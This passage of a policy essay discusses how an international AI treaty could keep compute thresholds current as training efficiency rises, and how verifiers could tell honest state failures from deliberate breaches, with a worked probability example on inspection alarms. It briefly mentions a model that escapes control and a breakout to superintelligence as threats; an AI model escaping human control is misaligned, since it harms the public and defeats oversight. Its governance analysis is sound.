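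All these figures assume that the trend holds, and even the past trend is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of models, all Meta's, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of training, which they couldn't test. A treaty might slow the trend if it restricted research on training methods, as the MIRI draft would.

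Still, sixfold a year is a reasonable central estimate. A project of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2,300 H100s running at half speed for 100 days, and one of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP would need about 65. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that to detect training to a fixed level of capability, governments must either monitor a growing share of the world's compute or monitor a large share from the start.

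The same paper estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with a sixfold annual efficiency gain, this makes a given capability almost eight times cheaper to reach each year, or about 60 times cheaper after two. A project that cost $10 million when governments signed would cost about $165,000 two years later, when they could enforce the treaty.

### Late states and outdated rules

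Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a member passes the necessary law in 2029. In 2028 a company there trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the ban was already binding, the state is in breach because its law came too late. Under the managerial theory, the remedy is help with drafting the law and perhaps more time.

In 2029 the law takes effect, and another company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, this model is as capable as one that would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, or 18 times the limit. The company has broken no rule and the state complies fully, but the treaty no longer prevents what its drafters wanted to prevent, a flaw it shares with the whaling quotas.

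Chayes and Chayes have less to say about the second company, because their theory is mainly about compliance and there has been no failure to comply. They do favour redesigning rules that don't work, as with the oil tankers, but the old tanker rule failed because nobody could check it, whereas an outdated compute limit might be very easy to check.

Extra time can also make the rule more outdated. When Russia stopped making CFCs five years late, the ozone layer still benefited from every tonne that Russia no longer produced. A late AI law may achieve much less, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no later law can recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best model anyone can download is six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A capability that exists only inside a few companies when a government signs a treaty could be freely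 available well before that government ratifies it.

Lowering a compute threshold is the right response only if the threshold is meant to keep models below a fixed level of danger. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models in the world, it might need to rise, as some critics of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold have argued, because those models tend to use more compute over time. Negotiators who hadn't agreed on the threshold's purpose could later disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

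### Ways to keep the rules current

The simplest remedy is to let a technical body revise the threshold. The EU AI Act already does something similar by letting the Commission change the 10²⁵ figure unless Parliament or the national governments object. Under the MIRI draft, the parties could also change the limits after the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues recommend limiting how many countries must approve such changes, and their council would begin with just the United States and China.

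The body would have to update its compute threshold often. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it halves about every four and a half months, so a threshold set at an annual conference would soon be out of date. The body could meet more often, or it could set the threshold well below the level it is concerned about and let the margin shrink until the next meeting.

Tacit acceptance makes such revisions binding more quickly. A change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object beforehand, so a government can accept it by doing nothing. Shipping treaties have updated their safety rules this way for decades, and the ozone treaty's adjustments even bind countries that voted against them. But national laws can still lag. One change to the chemical weapons treaty bound every state in six months but was still missing from many national laws five years later.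 Tacit acceptance would work much better if the treaty also required national laws to refer directly to the treaty's current threshold.

An automatic schedule avoids repeated decisions. The treaty could, for example, cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every January unless the parties vote to stop it. The rate is hard to choose. If the schedule assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true figure was sixfold, the threshold after two years would be four times too high, which is still far better than the 36-fold error from leaving it alone. If the schedule assumed sixfold and the true figure was threefold, the threshold would be four times too low, and companies would lose projects no more dangerous than those the drafters had meant to allow.

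A schedule also needs a lower limit. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that fell sixfold every year would drop below 10²² within four years and then apply to projects that need only a few chips. Before then, the parties would have to decide whether they could still enforce the threshold or should rely on capability tests instead.

Duties can also apply provisionally, before the treaty takes effect. The Vienna Convention permits this if the states agree, and GATT applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it. But governments accepted many of GATT's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and some of those exceptions lasted for decades. Provisional duties for AI should therefore be ones a government can carry out with its existing powers. It could promise to report its large data centres and the chips it imports, or to withhold public money from projects above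 the limit. Countries with strong emergency or export powers could probably do more.

A short grace period with milestones would suit the parts of a treaty that do need new laws. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests an order for those milestones. All but one of its members have named a national authority, 153 have fully enacted its central bans and 150 have the matching penalties, but only 130 have the complete set of laws. An AI treaty could require each government to name a responsible office within three months and pass a brief ban with penalties within a year, with the more complicated inspection rules to follow. Scher and colleagues likewise describe a staged version of their agreement that builds up to the full set of controls.

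Milestones are most useful if missing one has consequences. A government that missed one might be unable to import more AI chips until it caught up, so its AI industry would grow more slowly while its legislation was late. The EU's experience shows the risk of setting milestones that can't be met until others finish their own work. If companies can't comply without technical standards, the treaty needs a deadline for the standards, and perhaps a simple default rule that applies if they are late.

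### Would states hand over this power?

Most of these remedies require governments to accept rules they haven't yet seen, and many would refuse. If a technical body halved the threshold, it could outlaw a half-finished project on which a company had already spent a billion dollars in chips and electricity. Legislators would ask why foreign officials should decide this. The US Senate objected when its own president tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty without its consent, so it would probably also object to an international body changing the central number in a treaty it had approved.

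The chemical and ozone treaties are evidence that states sometimes accept such power, but they are weaker precedents than they look. The 2019 changes covered poisons that few companies had a commercial reason to make. CFCs were valuable, but manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses. Training compute has no obvious substitute, and some governments believe their security depends on having more of it than their rivals. Downs and colleagues would expect states to hand over control most readily where they have the least to lose.

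Governments might accept a narrower arrangement, in which the treaty lets the technical body lower the threshold by at most a factor of six a year, and only on published evidence about training efficiency. Larger changes would need a vote. Projects that had started legally could finish under the old limit if their developers had registered them in advance, which would protect investment but might cause a rush to register. A state that couldn't accept a change could opt out by a fixed date, provided the others could then stop selling it chips.

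The option to opt out would be a serious weakness if the United States or China used it, because the other would probably follow. The two governments could avoid this by controlling all revisions themselves, as they would at first under the MIRI draft. Revisions would be quick when they agreed, but a disagreement would leave the old threshold in place, and other countries would have to follow limits they had no part in setting.

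The automatic schedule may be the easiest of these to accept, because legislators would see and approve each year's threshold when they ratified, instead of giving somebody else the power to choose it later. The threshold would also keep falling if the United States and China couldn't agree on a revision, so a government that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade the other.

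## Can an honest failure be told from a deliberate breach?

A government that exceeds a compute limit can say that its legislation was delayed, that it read the rule differently, or that a company acted without its knowledge. If the explanation is true, the managerial remedies make sense, but if it is false, extra time lets the government finish the work that broke the limit. The other parties must usually judge whether the explanation is true without seeing the government's internal papers.

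### Signs of good faith

A government can probably reassure others most by reporting its own breach before anyone else discovers it, as Russia did over the CFC deadline. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish a false declaration from an accurate declaration of something the rules forbid. A state that openly declares a forbidden training run is hardly hiding it, though it may have misread the rule or be testing it.

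A party that cheats can also report its own breach. It might admit to a small excess so that its partners stop looking for a larger one, or confess only when it learns that somebody is about to expose it. A report is more convincing if nobody was close to finding the breach and later checks find nothing it left out.

Accepting inspection is another sign of an honest failure, because a state with something to hide has more to fear from inspectors. But a cheating state may agree because it expects them to find nothing, or agree in principle and then argue about procedure for months. Consent is stronger evidence if the inspectors choose the site and arrive quickly.

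Refusing inspection is also ambiguous, because an honest state may have secrets unrelated to the treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres do national security work. Chayes and Chayes recall that the United States had long insisted on on-site inspection in arms control, but backed away when the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited inspection in 1987. That reluctance is poor evidence that the United States planned to cheat.

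The direction of a state's errors can also help distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate breaches. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a country look worse than it is, as when Zambia counted refrigerants twice. If each error is equally likely to help or hurt the state, the chance that ten in a row will help it is 1 in 1,024. But one-sided errors can be innocent. An engineer who always leaves out recalculated operations will report too little compute every time. A cheating state could also disguise the pattern by adding a few harmless errors against itself. And a country with only two or three large training runs a year may never make enough errors to show a pattern.

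Finally, a state that misunderstood a rule can be expected to change its conduct once the others have explained it. Stopping CFC production also ended the benefit of cheating, but a developer that stops after training an AI model still has the model. A deliberate violator could therefore finish the training run, apologise and promise to follow the rule in future. Correction is much better evidence of an honest mistake if the state also gives up what it gained, for instance by deleting the model under supervision, although it would be hard to prove that no copies remain.

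If a company broke the rules, the other parties also need to know whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to find out. A host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before an international inspector does. If it reports the violation, the company is probably to blame, but if it stays silent, the government may be complicit.

This test is unfair to weak governments. A ministry with only a few technical staff may stay silent about a failure because it hasn't detected it. Help with monitoring would therefore make the government better able to comply and make its silence more informative.

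### What an alarm proves

None of these signs is conclusive, but each can change how likely cheating seems. In an invented example, the party under review is cheating in 5 percent of annual reviews. An alarm, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use, catches 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest parties. When the other parties ask to inspect those flagged, 80 percent of the cheats refuse and 20 percent of the honest parties do, so cheats are four times as likely to refuse.

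| Result of the review | Cheating | Honest | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| No alarm | 20 | 1,805 | 1% |
| Alarm | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| Alarm, then refusal | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Alarm, then acceptance | 16 | 76 | 17% |

Most alarms are false, even though the alarm is fairly accurate, because honest parties outnumber cheats by 19 to one. A party that refuses is much more likely to be cheating, but almost a quarter of those that refuse are honest. Acceptance lowers the chance that a party is cheating, but that chance is still over three times what it was before the alarm.

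The 77 percent depends on how often honest states refuse. If many of them have secrets to protect and cheating states are only twice as likely to refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating to 63 percent. A treaty can make refusal more informative by making inspection less intrusive. Baker and colleagues describe tests that would run on secured computers and reveal to the inspector little more than whether the party complied. An honest state would have fewer reasons to refuse such a test.

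They add that a treaty could make refusal itself a procedural violation. The parties could then act on the refusal without first proving what the state was hiding, much as the SALT II rule on silo shelters removed the need to prove a motive.

It is unclear whether inspections can be made this discreet. Daley calls separating evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn "filterability", and thinks nobody yet knows whether it would work for AI data centres against a determined state. He also describes a vicious circle in which states share less data because they fear spying, the missing data leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic critics use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

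The starting figure of 5 percent also matters a great deal, and some analysts would put it much higher for China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They also cite China's record on trade agreements and the Soviet record on arms control.

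If half of the parties cheated, the same alarm would be right 94 percent of the times it went off, and there would still be a 17 percent chance that a party that set off no alarm was cheating. Dodge and Hochberg also consider meaningful verification almost impossible. If they are right, the absence of an alarm would be even weaker evidence of compliance.

Their point about unequal domestic enforcement is reasonable. But someone who is certain that a state will cheat can't learn anything from its conduct, because even a clean inspection can look like successful concealment. China's record is also more mixed than they allow. After outside measurements exposed the illegal CFC-11 trade, the Chinese government suppressed most of it, although it would have far more reason to protect a leading AI developer than it had to protect small foam factories.

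### How much error could an AI agreement tolerate?

Chayes and Chayes expect states to demand stricter compliance with security treaties, but they find that even these treaties survived many breaches. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without any serious move to withdraw, and the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The violations didn't threaten the central bargain that neither side would build a nationwide missile defence. Carter administration officials set a similarly practical standard for verification, that it should detect significant cheating in time to respond.

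Chayes and Chayes also think that people exaggerate how quickly treaties unravel, since a state that benefits from a treaty will often keep to it while others cheat. But they accept that some treaties could collapse once defection passes a critical level. An AI agreement would be more exposed to this than most because the United States and China do most of the advanced AI development, so a serious breach by either could end the agreement.

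Scher and colleagues would allow almost no error on the central rule. They write that a successful breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and compare the danger of one such system to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The alarm in the example falls far short of that standard. If states made ten serious attempts to cheat, it would have only about an 11 percent chance of catching all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). An alarm that caught 99 percent of cheats would still have nearly a 10 percent chance of missing at least one of the ten. Better detection should also discourage some attempts, but nobody can say how many.

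The opposite view is that a single breach rarely decides a contest between large states. A rival that discovers one can train a comparable model, strengthen its defences or leave the treaty. Daley's proposal for limited monitoring assumes something like this. It would warn the United States and China of each other's large training runs, which is useful if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. He accepts that if a lead could be decisive, the leading country would have little reason to join.

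These views are easier to reconcile if the size of the breach matters. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level they consider dangerous with current methods. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. One more model of that size would hardly do irreversible harm, but a secret run a hundred or a thousand times larger might.

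A treaty could therefore tolerate some error just above the limit but very little far above it. Detection roughly allows for this, since large projects need more chips and power, which makes them easier to find. The margin would shrink as developers learned to do more with less compute, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden data centres.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the response to them. If an alarm leads only to a polite question, the 95 honest parties in the example lose a few days of their officials' time. If it leads to sanctions or a military strike, alarms that are right only 46 percent of the time are far too unreliable.

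Calculation alone can't set these levels. Daley recounts that in the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much access it would give, rather than on seismology. The treaty that followed didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

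### Handling a suspected breach

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed procedure. Any party may raise a concern about an "ambiguous situation" or a possible violation. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can call for an inspection, and the host must give access within 24 hours. The draft limits such inspections to 20 a year for each country.

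These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they leave time for a lot of computation. The roughly 23,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about 10²⁴ operations in a day. If the council approved an inspection immediately after the five days, inspectors could arrive on the sixth, when the chips might already have done six times the permitted amount of training. Daley calls the discovery of a breach "information, not a warning" when it comes after a developer has trained and copied a model.

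The draft therefore also provides ways to stop a run. The technical body may pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and a government that discovers a run above the limit must halt it and report it. Neither step requires proof of bad intent, which seems right because a model that escapes control is just as dangerous if its developer exceeded the limit by mistake. The duty to report also gives an honest government something definite to do, and makes a failure to report more suspicious.

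The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. (Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a country takes no part in drafting the recommendation on its own case.) Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and see all of the technical body's data. That may help detect a breach, but satellites and intercepted messages can't always replace a visit.

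The draft treats intent more harshly. It presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without permission is aimed at creating superintelligence. This would include development by a company that merely miscounted its operations. If there is "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence, a party may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

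The draft requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, says sanctions or other peaceful measures should come first except in emergencies, and has the council review each case afterwards. But it doesn't say how strong credible evidence has to be, so a frightened government might consider an alarm with a 46 percent chance of being right credible enough. A better rule would still allow a run to be stopped without proof of motive, but would require much stronger evidence of concealment before anyone used force.

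Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or activity in question. If doubt remained, it could seek more intrusive checks, demand that some chips be switched off during the inquiry, or impose part of a penalty. An investigation would be expensive for the suspected state, so even honest states would have a reason to keep good records. Partial penalties would sometimes fall on honest states, but they would deter a state from committing many doubtful violations that add up to a serious one.

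They would also verify compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices to monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The invented example shows the benefit of layers. Suppose a second alarm is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the parties act only when both alarms go off, they flag 64 cheats and about 5 honest parties, so a flagged party has about a 93 percent chance of being a cheat, but they miss 36 cheats. If they act on either alarm, they miss only 4 cheats but flag about 185 honest parties. The parties therefore have good reason to ask questions after one alarm, and a much better basis for penalties after two. The gain would be smaller if the same faulty record could set off both.

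The steps that Baker and colleagues recommend mostly separate strong evidence from weak evidence, rather than deliberate breaches from honest ones. But their human sources could help establish intent. If a power meter reveals that somebody trained a model, an engineer may know whether a manager ordered the staff to hide it. Employees can also lie or be too frightened to talk, so Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods work.

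*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, instead suggests that states try to prevent some breaches by using AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If an official told such an agent to attack a computer network that the treaty protected, the agent would refuse. The parties would have to settle how agents should interpret the treaty, perhaps by using the Vienna Convention's rules or by setting up a special tribunal.

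This could make intent easier to judge in some cases. If an agent broke the treaty because it misread an unclear clause, its instructions and records might show an honest mistake. Evidence that somebody had removed the restriction beforehand would suggest a deliberate breach. But other states would need to verify which agents a government was really using. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, so it wouldn't explain why a private company had exceeded a training limit.

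The United States and China have so far agreed on something much more modest. In September 2026 they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), the summit produced no formal AI agreement, so the incident channel has no treaty limit to help enforce.

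The American announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, but neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for answering questions about one.

Even so, the channel could help an honest government report an accident before its rival discovers it and assumes the worst. A dishonest government could send a false explanation through it, but the other side would then have a specific claim to check against its own intelligence. If the two countries later agree on limits, they could make the channel more useful by deciding which events each must report, how quickly, and with what evidence.
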